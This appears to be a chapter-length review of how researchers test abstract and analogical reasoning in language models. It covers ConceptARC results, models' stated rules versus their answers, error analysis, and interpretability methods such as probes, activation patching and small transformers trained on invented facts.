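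### ConceptARC

Testers can also vary the whole task. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, tested a program that had come second in a 2020 ARC competition. The program had solved one task that required identifying the colour of the topmost stripe and another that required moving every object to a red boundary. It solved 29 per cent of new tasks about top and bottom and 8 per cent of new tasks about boundaries.

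Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, turned this idea into a full test in the ARC format. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with ten tasks per concept and three test inputs per task, for a total of 480 test inputs. In one "same and different" task, the solver keeps only objects with the same shape. In another, it keeps only lines with the same orientation, and in a third, it compares two halves of the grid. A shortcut might solve one of these tasks, but it is unlikely to solve all ten for the concept. Moskvichev and colleagues admit that a few tasks have more than one reasonable answer and that copying the input solves a few others, so they put more weight on the score for a concept than on any single task.

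Researchers tested 415 people and allowed three guesses per input. People averaged 91 per cent across the concepts, and GPT-4 averaged 19 per cent. The winner of the 2020 competition, a program that searched for combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, averaged 51 per cent. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks for the same concepts. Each task has three demonstrations and ten test inputs. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open-weight models they tested, got 63 per cent of the inputs right. It solved at least one input on 93 per cent of tasks but all ten on only 23 per cent.

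If the model had, for each task, either a rule that always worked or no rule, it would solve all ten inputs on about 63 per cent of tasks. If it failed at random on 37 per cent of inputs, it would solve all ten on about 1 per cent of tasks (0.63¹⁰). The real figure lies between these, so the model may often have a partly correct rule, or it may have the right rule and slip more on some tasks than on others. A small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch gives some support to the first explanation for systems of its kind. It fully solved 2 per cent of tasks with three examples per task and 58 per cent with 24, perhaps because more examples rule out more partial rules. For the language models, scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

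### Asking for the rule

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to give both a rule and a grid for each of the 480 original inputs. The models received each task as digits or as an image, and in some conditions they could run Python code. Only one attempt counted. The table shows the percentage of correct grids for four reasoning models at roughly medium effort.

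| | Text | Text with Python | Image | Image with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| o4-mini | 70.8 | 77.7 | 8.1 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |

In the 2023 study, people saw images and scored 73 per cent on their first attempts. Three models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o, scored below 15 per cent on text and close to zero on images. The researchers rejected grids with extra brackets or commas. Accepting them would have raised Claude's score from 60.2 to 72.5 per cent.

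The team then sorted the rules from o3, Gemini, Claude and people into three categories by hand. An "intended" rule captures the concept the designer had in mind, an "unintended" rule fits the demonstrations but misses that concept, and an "incorrect" rule doesn't fit the demonstrations. One task, for example, is to extract an object from a patterned background. o3's rule was to find the one colour missing from the first row and first column, then crop the grid around it. This fits all three demonstrations but has nothing to do with objects. When four team members independently classified a sample of 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on about 85 per cent on average.

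The next table covers only correct grids, from the text condition with Python for the models. The figures are percentages.

| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27 per cent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7 per cent of people's. The human figure is much less certain, because nearly a fifth of people's rules were unclear or missing. Leaving those out raises it to 9 per cent. Counting them all as unintended or incorrect would raise it to 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's, though it is unlikely that they all were. The 2023 study had also excluded 55 of its 482 participants for empty or nonsensical explanations, which probably makes people's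 rules look somewhat better than they were.

People also had no digits to exploit. Beger and colleagues concede that people might find the same shortcuts if they worked from digits, and that nobody has tested this. When they replaced the digits with symbols in a preliminary experiment, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 fell by about 14 points in each of two runs. Some of its success evidently depended on the familiar digits, either because they allowed shortcuts or because the model had practice with that format.

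### Do unintended rules matter?

A rule that a designer didn't intend may still be a good one. In one "inside and outside" task, Gemini decided what to recolour by checking whether neighbouring black cells connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers classed this rule as unintended, but having a path to the edge is a reasonable definition of being outside. The "unintended" label partly measures whether a solver describes a puzzle as its designer would.

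Success on the test inputs is a better guide to whether a rule is any good. The published percentages for o3, in the text condition with Python, imply these counts:

| Rule stated by o3 | Right grids | Wrong grids | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 | 96% |
| Unintended | 76 | 61 | 55% |
| Incorrect | 23 | 42 | 35% |
| Unclear or missing | 0 | 3 | 0% |

When o3 stated an unintended rule, its answer was correct only a little more than half of the time, even though the rule fitted every demonstration. Some of these errors may have occurred because o3 resorted to such rules on harder tasks. Still, the result is good evidence that the distinction between intended and unintended rules predicts which answers will hold up on new inputs.

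Scoring the stated rule as well as the grid can also change how models compare. o3 and Claude each stated the intended rule on about 57 per cent of inputs, whether or not their grid was right, although o3's grid accuracy was 20 percentage points higher. Claude more often than o3 stated the intended rule but then drew the wrong grid, or the right one in the wrong format.

With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid. Gemini stated the rule 23.5 per cent of the time and drew the right grid 5.8 per cent of the time. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place, so their accuracy on images underestimates how often they find the rule.

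### Sorting the errors

A tester can often classify wrong answers even without a stated rule. These are possible wrong answers to the extra item in the puzzle about bars, for which the intended answer is 222 / 000 / 000:

| Answer | Likely error | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| 000 / 000 / 777 | Rival rule, correctly applied | More items that separate the two rules |
| 222 / 000 | Right rule, with a row left out | The same rule on smaller grids |
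| 222 / 000 / 777 | Copied input | Items on which copying is clearly wrong |
| The right grid with extra commas | Format | Mark again with looser formatting |
| 505 / 050 / 505 | No recognisable rule | Ask for the rule |

The tester should fix the categories before looking at the answers, have two people sort them independently and report how often they agree.

Two solvers with 80 per cent accuracy may make very different errors. If one mostly leaves out rows, its accuracy should improve on smaller grids or with a drawing tool. If the other mostly follows a different rule from the intended one, it will do well on items where both rules give the same answer and fail almost every item where they don't. Moskvichev and colleagues found that people made many errors of the first kind. One person, for example, copied an object into a rectangle, as the task required, but deleted the original. The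 competition programs' errors were harder to interpret.

Errors can have several causes. In the text condition with Python, o3 beat people on "count" tasks (80 per cent against 61), where the answer is often a single row or column. It did far worse than people on "clean up" tasks (47 against 89), which require redrawing the whole grid with the stray cells removed. Beger and colleagues take this as a sign that models have trouble producing complex grids. However, about half of the models' rules that fit the "clean up" tasks were also unintended, so trouble drawing grids can't be the whole explanation.

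### Is the stated rule the one that produced the answer?

A model, like a person, might reach its answer one way and then write down a plausible rule that played no part in it. In the text condition, the stated rule matched the grid the model had drawn in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. Careless mismatches were therefore rare, but the model wrote the rule and the grid in the same reply and could have fitted one to the other.

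A stronger test is to turn the stated rule into a program, run it on inputs the model hasn't seen, and compare the results with the model's own answers. Agreement on right answers proves little, because any good rule would produce them. The most informative items are those the stated rule gets wrong. If a model states the larger-digit rule and then answers 000 / 000 / 777 to the extra item, it very probably used that rule, but if it gives that answer after stating the upper-bar rule, it didn't use the rule it stated.

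In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models a task that would suit this test. The models had to work out from labelled examples which objects a made-up word such as "wudsy" described. The objects differed only in size, colour and shape, so a tester could easily turn a stated rule such as "blue or small, but not both" into a program.

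The model should give its new answers in a separate conversation, because it might otherwise follow the rule it has written down. But it may use a different rule each time. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 inputs three times, a model's rule fell into the same class in all three runs only about 55 per cent of the time. The tester therefore needs to collect both the rule and the answers several times.

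Another test is to change the rule in the model's written reasoning, for instance from "upper" to "lower", and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not use the written rule to reach it. Evidence from inside the model can also help.

### Scoring rules in 2026

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tests five uses of each rule. The model has to write the rule as a program, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and find an input that would produce a given output. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and on 50 new tasks.

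| | Public: ordinary test | Public: all five uses | New: ordinary test | New: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17 | 2 |

Much of the drop comes from asking five questions instead of one. A solver that passes each of five independent tests 85 per cent of the time will pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. A fairer comparison used 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Testing each of five different uses once exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, only somewhat more than the 20.2 per cent for testing one use five times. There are no human scores for the five uses.

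Models that have correctly written a rule as a program sometimes contradict it in their other answers, but not very often. The published counts for the public tasks in *PotARCin* imply that models with a correct program misjudged 7 per cent of pairs, failed to invent a valid pair 16 per cent of the time and failed to find a valid input 10 per cent of the time. *PotARCin* also reports that models "frequently contradict" these rules. When the program was correct and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21 per cent of the time, but this figure was almost guaranteed to be low because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer.

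The wrong pairs that models accepted most often were generally mistakes made by people. On the new tasks, GPT-5.4 accepted 47 per cent of these human mistakes and at most 3 per cent of each kind of machine-made wrong pair. People's near misses are therefore good for test items that distinguish one rule from another, provided the tester checks that no other sensible rule allows them.

Marking rules by hand takes a lot of work, and Beger and colleagues could not get language models to do it well enough. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which uses text games with hidden rules, had more success by giving the judging model the true rule and a 0-to-2 scale. On 99 sampled explanations, the judge agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

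*Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026) found that models with more accurate rules also gave more accurate answers, which suggests that accuracy is often a fair guide to whether a model has found the right rule. The comparison between o3 and Claude is a clear exception, and a trend across models can't show whether any particular answer came from the right rule.

In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a model tries to discover a hidden rule about words by proposing examples and learning whether they fit. The model therefore has to find for itself the examples that distinguish one possible rule from another. Among 12 models, those that proposed examples meant to disprove their current rule did better than those that tried to confirm it. In failed games, the models more often proposed rules about surface properties of the words instead of their meaning.

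## Looking inside a model for relational mapping

Accuracy, errors and stated rules are all outputs, and very different processes can produce the same output. If researchers can download a model, they can also record and change the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, which gives more direct evidence about the process that produced it.

For each token in a text, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called its activity at that position, and updates the list in a series of layers. Within each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's list at the final position.

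### Two methods on one analogy

Lee and colleagues use analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ...", where the answer is George Orwell. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read something, here the relation "author of", from the model's activity. A tester could build one like this:

1. Give the model many analogies. In half of them the first pair is a book and its author, and in the other half it is a book and its main character, as in "*Persuasion* is to Anne Elliot".
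2. Record the activity *h* at the end of the first pair ("Austen" or "Elliot") in one layer.
3. Find weights *w* and a constant *b* that make w·h + b positive for authors and negative for characters.
4. Try the probe on books that played no part in step 3.

If the probe is nearly always right, something in the activity separates the two groups, but it may not be the relation. Jane Austen is a writer in any sentence, so the probe may have learned only to recognise writers. Including false pairs, such as "*Oliver Twist* is to Jane Austen", would help to rule this out.

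Activation patching replaces part of the model's activity and measures the effect on its answer:

1. Run the Jane Austen prompt and store the activity at "Austen".
2. Run "*Persuasion* is to Anne Elliot as *1984* is to ...", for which the answer is Winston Smith.
3. Run the second prompt again, but put the stored activity in place of the activity at "Elliot".
4. See whether the answer changes.

If the answer changed to George Orwell, that would mean the stored activity carried something the model uses to choose between an author and a character. If it changed to Jane Austen, that would suggest the activity carried only her name.

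Only patching tests what the model uses, because a probe is a separate program that doesn't change the model's computation. For example, a model's activity might consist of two numbers, where the answer depends only on the first but the second happens to track the relation perfectly. A probe could read the relation from the second number without error, yet patching that number would never change the answer. *When Models Know More Than They Say* cites a warning to this effect from Yonatan Belinkov, who has reviewed research on probes.

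A patch often makes an answer more likely without making it the model's first choice. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, therefore measure how much of the lost performance a patch restores. They compare an intact prompt with a corrupted one, for example one with the wrong words in its examples:

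(log p(patched) − log p(corrupted)) / (log p(intact) − log p(corrupted))

Here *p* is the probability of the right answer. If it is 0.80 for the intact prompt, 0.05 for the corrupted one and 0.40 after the patch, the patch restores log 8 / log 16, or 75 per cent. Xu's team also removes part of the activity to see whether the model needs it, and keeps only that part to see whether it is enough. The two tests can give different results, because a model may have more than one way to reach an answer.

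### Finding a relation and applying it

Lee and colleagues studied Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, whose names end with their size in billions of parameters. They used prompts such as "The author of *1984* is" to check that the model knew both facts in each analogy, and dropped the analogies where it didn't. They also dropped any analogy that the model could complete from "*1984* is to" alone, since mere association would explain such an answer. From the rest, they took 500 analogies that each model completed correctly and 500 that it got wrong.

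They then blocked the final position from using information from earlier positions, one at a time. Blocking "*Persuasion*" had little effect, but blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle-to-upper layers had a larger one. In failed analogies, blocking the word "as" also often changed the answer.

To find out what information these positions contained, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies activity into a second prompt and uses the model's continuation to interpret it. The second prompt lists pairs with their relations, such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of", and ends with "*Persuasion* is to x", with the copied activity in place of x. If the model continues with "author of", the relation counts as present. The method recovered facts about the individual items whether or not the model had solved the analogy, but it recovered the relation much less often when the model had failed.

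A weakness of this method is that the second prompt already names *Persuasion*, so a model that received only Jane Austen's identity could work out the relation "author of" from the prompt. When the copied activity comes from "*1984*", the prompt even names George Orwell. The gap between successes and failures suggests that the copied activity contained more than identities, unless the failures also involved relations that are harder to name.

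The repair experiments used analogies the model got wrong with the relations "author of", "composer of" and "official language of". First, the researchers replaced the first pair with one from a successful analogy with the same relation. If the model still failed, they copied the activity at the pair's second item into the position of "as".

| Per cent | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
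| Failures fixed by a new first pair | 38.4 | 35.6 | 32.3 |
| Remaining failures fixed by patching | 38.1 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| All failures fixed | 61.9 | 55.3 | 49.8 |

For Gemma, 61.6 per cent of the failures remained after the first step, and patching fixed 38.1 per cent of those, or 23.5 per cent of all the failures. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models often have the relation but fail to apply it to the new item. People, by contrast, mainly have trouble finding the relation.

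The patching figures are probably too high. The researchers tried every combination of a layer to copy from and a layer to copy into, 1,600 in the 40-layer Llama-2-13B, and reported the best result. Copying the activity at "Jane Austen" might also just make writers' names more likely, which would help a lot when the answer has to be a writer. Copying the activity at a writer's name in an unrelated sentence would test this, but the study reports no such control.

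### Do the right stories line up?

Lee and colleagues tested story analogies with 360 questions, using versions of the models trained to follow instructions. Each question has a source story, an analogous story that shares few things with it, and a distractor that shares many of its nouns. A model had to choose the analogous story in both orders of the options, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Gemma-2-9B got 61 per cent right, Qwen2.5-14B 55 per cent and Llama-2-13B 42 per cent.

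A probe on Qwen's activity distinguished analogous pairs of stories from distractor pairs with an average accuracy of 82.9 per cent across layers 20 to 30, where guessing would give 50 per cent. But by design, the distractors share more nouns with the source story than the analogous stories do, so a probe could also do well by classifying pairs with fewer shared nouns as analogous. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the analogy.

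Their other measure, the Mutual Alignment Score, is more informative. It counts the tokens in two stories that are each other's closest match in the model's activity, then divides by the number of tokens in the shorter story. Suppose that one story contains "water" and "house" and the other "air" and "lungs", with these invented similarities:

| | air | lungs |
|---|---|---|
| water | 0.7 | 0.3 |
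| house | 0.6 | 0.5 |

"Water" and "air" are each other's closest match. "House" is also closest to "air", but "air" is closer to "water", so "house" has no partner and the score is 1/2. If a later layer raised the similarity of "house" and "lungs" to 0.65, the score would be 1.

When the models chose correctly, the source lined up better with the analogous story than with the distractor, most clearly in the middle layers. When they chose wrongly, it lined up better with the distractor in most layers. Shared nouns can't easily explain the first result, because they should favour the distractor.

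However, nobody changed the alignment to see whether the answer would change too, so alignment might accompany a right answer without helping to produce it. The score also measures only whether each token has one partner. If a model aligned "the dog chases the cat" with "the policeman chases the thief" by pairing dog with thief and cat with policeman, it would get a perfect score even though the analogy was wrong.

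### Probes against prompted answers

*When Models Know More Than They Say* compares what a probe can read from a model with the model's answers to prompts. In the narrative task, which uses 872 stories from ARN, the model or probe ranks candidate stories by how analogous they are to a given story. The rhetorical task is to find passages in Augustine's Latin sermons that are built the same way as a given passage.

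The measure is mean average precision, which is 1 when every correct candidate ranks above every incorrect one. If an item's two correct candidates rank first and fourth, for example, its score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

| Mean average precision | Narrative | Rhetorical |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| The same model, prompted | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
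| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Distance between passages only | not tested | 0.98 |

On narratives, the probe and the prompted answers agree, but probably because both did poorly. When prompted, the 1B model ranked an analogous story above a non-analogous one 49 per cent of the time, and an 8B model did so 45 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The probe scored only slightly higher than a plain comparison of the model's activity on the stories (0.32). It used an average over all the words of a story, which may have obscured the plot, so the information could still be present in a form the probe couldn't detect.

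The title's claim therefore rests on the rhetorical task, where the probe did five times as well as the prompted model. But parallel passages in a sermon are usually close together, and a program that used only the distance between passages beat the probe. The probe used the model's activity across the whole sermon, which can reflect position, while the prompted models received their candidates in random order to remove that cue. So the gap may have little to do with information about rhetoric that the model encoded but couldn't use in its answers.

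### Heads that turn tokens into roles

The clearest patching evidence comes from a much simpler task. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of random tokens that follow the pattern ABA or ABB. Llama 3.1 70B completed 95 per cent of them correctly after two examples.

| Prompt | First example | Second example | To complete | Answer |
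|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

Both prompts have the same answer, "ks", and their examples end in the same tokens, "iac" and "ptest". Only the roles of these tokens differ. For instance, "iac" repeats the first token of its example in the ABA prompt and the second in the ABB prompt. The researchers copied activity at the ends of the examples from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If that activity represented only tokens, the answer should stay "ks". If it represented roles, the model should apply ABB to "ks ixe" and shift towards "ixe", which is neither prompt's answer. The model did shift towards "ixe".

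Yang and colleagues found three types of attention head that together explain this:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, mark a token by its role, for example as a repeat of the first token.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, predict which role comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in late layers, find the token that fills that role.

Patching individual heads had modest effects. Even for the most influential heads, it multiplied the odds of the expected new answer against the old one by only roughly 1.6 for abstraction heads, 2.7 for induction heads and 3.3 for retrieval heads. The heads mattered more as a group. When the researchers switched off heads of any one type, starting with the most influential, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they chose heads at random, they had to switch off almost all of them for the same effect.

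The output of the first two types of head still depended partly on the particular tokens, but a classifier trained on that output with one set of tokens could tell ABA from ABB with over 98 per cent accuracy on entirely new tokens. All nine Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models in the study had the three types of head. The four GPT-2 models, which did badly on the task, showed no robust sign of abstraction heads.

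The same three stages appeared in letter-string puzzles about the next or previous letter, and in word analogies about synonyms and antonyms. But in the word analogies, attention heads that mattered for one relation often mattered little for another. The models may therefore use the same general procedure across relations, with partly different components for each.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* studied these stages in three families of models and found that they were already working before the models' accuracy was high. Copying internal activity between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent on prompts with no examples, and from 17 to 88 per cent on prompts with one.

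A high score on ABA puzzles doesn't guarantee this mechanism. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks only on such puzzles. They then swapped the average activity for ABA with that for ABB and counted how often the answer flipped to match. Nearly all answers flipped in networks trained with 500 or more different tokens. Networks trained with 100 tokens also reached 95 per cent accuracy, but only 5 per cent of their answers flipped. Li and Webb think these networks first relied on statistics about individual tokens, and the flip rate rose sharply after much longer training. The small networks developed abstraction heads but not the other two types, and applied the rule in another way.

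### Does a relation survive a change of format?

If a model represents the antonym relation itself, its activity should be similar whether the question is in English or French, open-ended or multiple-choice. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* looked for attention heads that behave this way in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and summed the outputs of the best three to form a concept vector. For the antonym and category relations, concept vectors were very similar across languages (0.8 on average, where 1 means identical in direction) and somewhat less similar for multiple choice (0.7). Sometimes the vector matched the right relation even when the model's answer was wrong.

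The search failed for "previous" and "next", the relations that most letter-string puzzles use. It scored each head by the correlation between how similar the head's outputs were across prompts and whether those prompts shared a relation. The best score was 0.75 for relations between words but only 0.16 for "previous" and "next". Yet the 70B model gave the right previous or next item in familiar lists, such as weekdays, 98 per cent of the time, so it could use these relations in familiar material even though the researchers found no shared representation of them.

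The paper links this to the model's trouble with unfamiliar alphabets, where its accuracy fell to zero from 35 per cent on the ordinary alphabet. The link is plausible but uncertain, because the test seems to have used only 20 puzzles per alphabet and 35 per cent is already poor. The method also finds only representations that a simple comparison of directions can detect.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) then asked, in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, whether models use concept vectors to answer. They studied seven relations in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked each model's attention heads by how consistently they represented a relation across formats, and separately by how much patching them raised the probability of the right answer. The top 20 heads in the two rankings shared at most four heads in any model, and none in Llama 3.1 70B.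 The summed output of the top heads in the patching ranking is called a function vector.

One example shows how the two kinds of vector differ. A prompt mixed English antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation, and gave "sweet" a probability of 2 per cent. The researchers then added vectors taken from separate antonym prompts:

| Format of the antonym prompts | Largest effect of the function vector | Largest effect of the concept vector |
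|---|---|---|
| English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French | "su", the start of *sucré*, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector carried the format as well as the relation, while the concept vector carried mostly the relation. But in the earlier study of Llama 3.1 70B, adding a concept vector on prompts without examples produced the right answer only 2 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for a function vector. Concept vectors seem to strengthen a relation already in the prompt rather than start the task. Opiełka and colleagues suggest either that concept vectors detect a relation and function vectors apply it, or that concept vectors are a backup that is rarely needed.

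Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads are largely the heads that make up function vectors (a correlation of 0.86). These heads can work the same way regardless of which tokens fill the roles, but they are probably still sensitive to how the question is laid out, which limits what can be concluded from the ABA result.

### Which rival explanations remain

| Rival explanation | Strongest evidence against it | Where it remains possible |
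|---|---|---|
| Recall of a seen item | Yang and colleagues' random tokens | Word analogies about well-known facts |
| Shortcut in the test | Lee and colleagues' removal of analogies solvable without the first pair | Hints about the type of answer |
| Surface similarity | Role patching on ABA and ABB | Stories, where failures lined up with the lookalike |
| Narrow rule for familiar material | Accurate completion of patterns in arbitrary tokens | "Previous" and "next"; changes of format |

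For ABA and ABB, the Llama 3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 models match tokens by role, and the patching shows that they use those roles to answer. This is strong evidence against recall and surface similarity as explanations of their answers. The matching is a very simple form of relational mapping, because the only relation is sameness and there are only two roles. The task has no causes and no competing systems of relations, so it can't show whether a model prefers connected relations, as structure-mapping theory says people do.

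The case is weaker for word analogies, because patching shows that the first pair affects the model's answer but not exactly what information the model uses from it. For stories, all the evidence from inside the models is correlational.

The models are also far from the strongest. Outside researchers can patch only models whose weights they can download, and the largest one studied here, from 2024, has 72 billion parameters. Most of the experiments examined the next token, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. The gap between scores of 0.35 and 0.82 on narrative analogies is a good reason not to assume GPT-5.2 works like a small Llama model.

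Researchers could try role patching on richer material, such as Gentner's story about Julius the mule. They would write a second version with the same mule, pears and window sill, in which Julius decides that the pears are rotten only after failing to reach them. They would then copy the model's activity on this version into its run on the original. If the model maps causes, the story it picks as the match should change from the one in which Cindy has a low opinion of the records before she is disappointed to the one in which she forms that opinion afterwards. Its choice should stay the same if it compares only objects.

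## What a small trained model can prove

Researchers who download a language model can change its internal activity, but they can't list everything in its training text. Some avoid this problem by training a small network from scratch on invented facts. They then know exactly what the network was trained on and can retrain it with one thing changed. Retraining a large model this way would cost far too much.

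*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a proof of concept. It reports that small networks learned to reason by analogy through training.

### What one success establishes

If a transformer trained only to predict the next token completes an analogy it hasn't seen, that proves such a model can do so, even if it is small and artificial. The result also shows that the network, the facts it was trained on and the training settings were together enough for it to succeed.

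The refutation doesn't show that such conditions are common. Ordinary text may look nothing like the invented facts, and a larger model may solve the same problems by another mechanism. It also covers only what the researchers chose to call analogy, which may be much narrower than the everyday meaning. Copycat had the same limits, but its designers built its mechanism by hand, while a trained network develops its own.

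A failure proves much less, because a network that fails under one set of conditions may succeed under another. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, trained a one-layer network on a task like inferring that someone who lives in Paris speaks French. The network learned the task when two of its matrices were separate, but failed when the researchers merged them into one, a common simplification in theoretical work. The merged matrix can represent every solution that the separate ones can, but training produced a different solution.

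### Two matched sets of entities

Minegishi and colleagues invented facts about two sets of ten entities. Each entity in the first set has a counterpart in the second, but the names don't show which entities are paired. Within each set, every entity has a link to each of the other nine, which makes 90 links per set. Each link in the first set has a relation label drawn at random from 10,000, and the matching link in the second set has the same label. For example, if label 4821 links A to B, it also links A's counterpart to B's counterpart.

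In the example below, the counterparts of A, B and C are P, Q and R.

| Kind of fact | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic: one link | A 4821 B; B 17 C | P 4821 Q; Q 17 R |
| Compositional: two links in a row | A 4821 17 C | P 4821 17 R |
| Analogical: an entity and its counterpart | A f P; B f Q; C f ? | |

The token f means "the counterpart in the other set." Minegishi and colleagues call it a functor, the term in category theory for a mapping that preserves relations between things. The network trains on all the atomic facts and nine tenths of the compositional and analogical facts, and is then tested on completing the rest. If "C f R" is missing from training, the network should still output R when given "C f".

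The standard network is a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It learns an embedding of 128 numbers for each token. In a version with ten entities, the network first learned its training facts, then completed new compositional facts, and only later completed new analogical ones. The delay before the last step grew with the number of entities.

Success on analogical facts depended heavily on the training settings. Weight decay, which pulls a network's adjustable numbers towards zero, sped up learning at strengths of 0.01 and 0.1. At a strength of 1, the network never learned the analogical facts, though it still learned the compositional ones. Networks with embeddings of 64 numbers almost never succeeded, those with 128 or 256 succeeded more often, and success became harder again at 512.

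Deeper networks also did worse at first, but they did well once the researchers tried other learning rates, so the early failures were weak evidence about depth. The researchers report no similar retuning for width, and the result for width 512 might change in the same way.

### Finding the counterpart by addition

Minegishi and colleagues think the network finds a counterpart by adding a vector:

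embedding of R ≈ embedding of C + embedding of f

This is the parallelogram that researchers had proposed for king and queen, with f as the step from one set to the other. The researchers support this account with three measurements. The attention head at f copied more from the source entity shortly before accuracy rose. The step from source to target pointed more nearly in the direction of f as accuracy rose. Finally, counterparts moved closer together, which the researchers measured with the Dirichlet energy:

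E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the embedding of entity i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The energy is therefore the sum of the squared distances between counterparts, with each pair counted twice. In this invented example, each embedding has only two numbers:

| | A | P | B | Q | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 2 × (8 + 8) = 32 |
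| After training | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 |

After training, adding (0, 1) leads from A to P and from B to Q, so one vector works for both pairs.

Low energy doesn't guarantee this. With P at (0.5, 0) and Q at (2, −0.5), the energy would be only 1, but the two steps would point in different directions. With P at (0, 10) and Q at (2, 10), the energy would be 400, but adding (0, 10) would work perfectly. Halving every coordinate would cut the energy to a quarter without changing the arrangement. The direction of the steps is therefore better evidence for addition than the energy. None of these measurements involves changing the embeddings to see whether the answer changes, and Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that they have little causal evidence.

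### One new pair per run

These experiments test analogy on very few items. Twenty entities make ten pairs of counterparts, so holding out a tenth of them leaves one pair to test. The researchers averaged three runs of each setting, so a standard accuracy figure comes from three answers. With ten entities, a tenth of the five pairs is half a pair, which they presumably rounded up. The appendix lists the training settings but not the number of test items. It also gives a batch size of 64, while the main text gives 32. Anyone repeating the work would need to find out which was used, because batch size affected how fast the network learned.

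Three correct answers can be enough for a proof of concept, because a network that picked at random from the second set would be right in all three runs only once in 1,000 tries.

Three runs per setting are far too few to compare settings. If half of all runs succeed under some setting, three runs will all succeed or all fail a quarter of the time. Chance may therefore explain much of the results for width.

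### Elimination or matching labels?

A network could find the missing counterpart by elimination, without using any relations. In a standard run, nine of the ten entities in the second set appear in training as answers to f, so only the tenth remains if each answer occurs once. Training works against this strategy because it lowers the probability of any answer that never follows f.

Matching labels is a more serious possibility. If a label marks only one link in each set, it identifies the counterparts at both ends of the link. To see how often this happens, take any link in the first set. Each of the other nine entities uses nine different labels out of *L*, and so avoids this link's label with probability 1 − 9/L. The chance that no other link in the set has the same label is

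(1 − 9/L)⁹

| Labels available | Links whose label is unique in the set | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99 per cent | Learned to complete new analogical facts |
| 1,000 | 92 per cent | Learned, then lost the ability |
| 100 | 43 per cent | Never learned |

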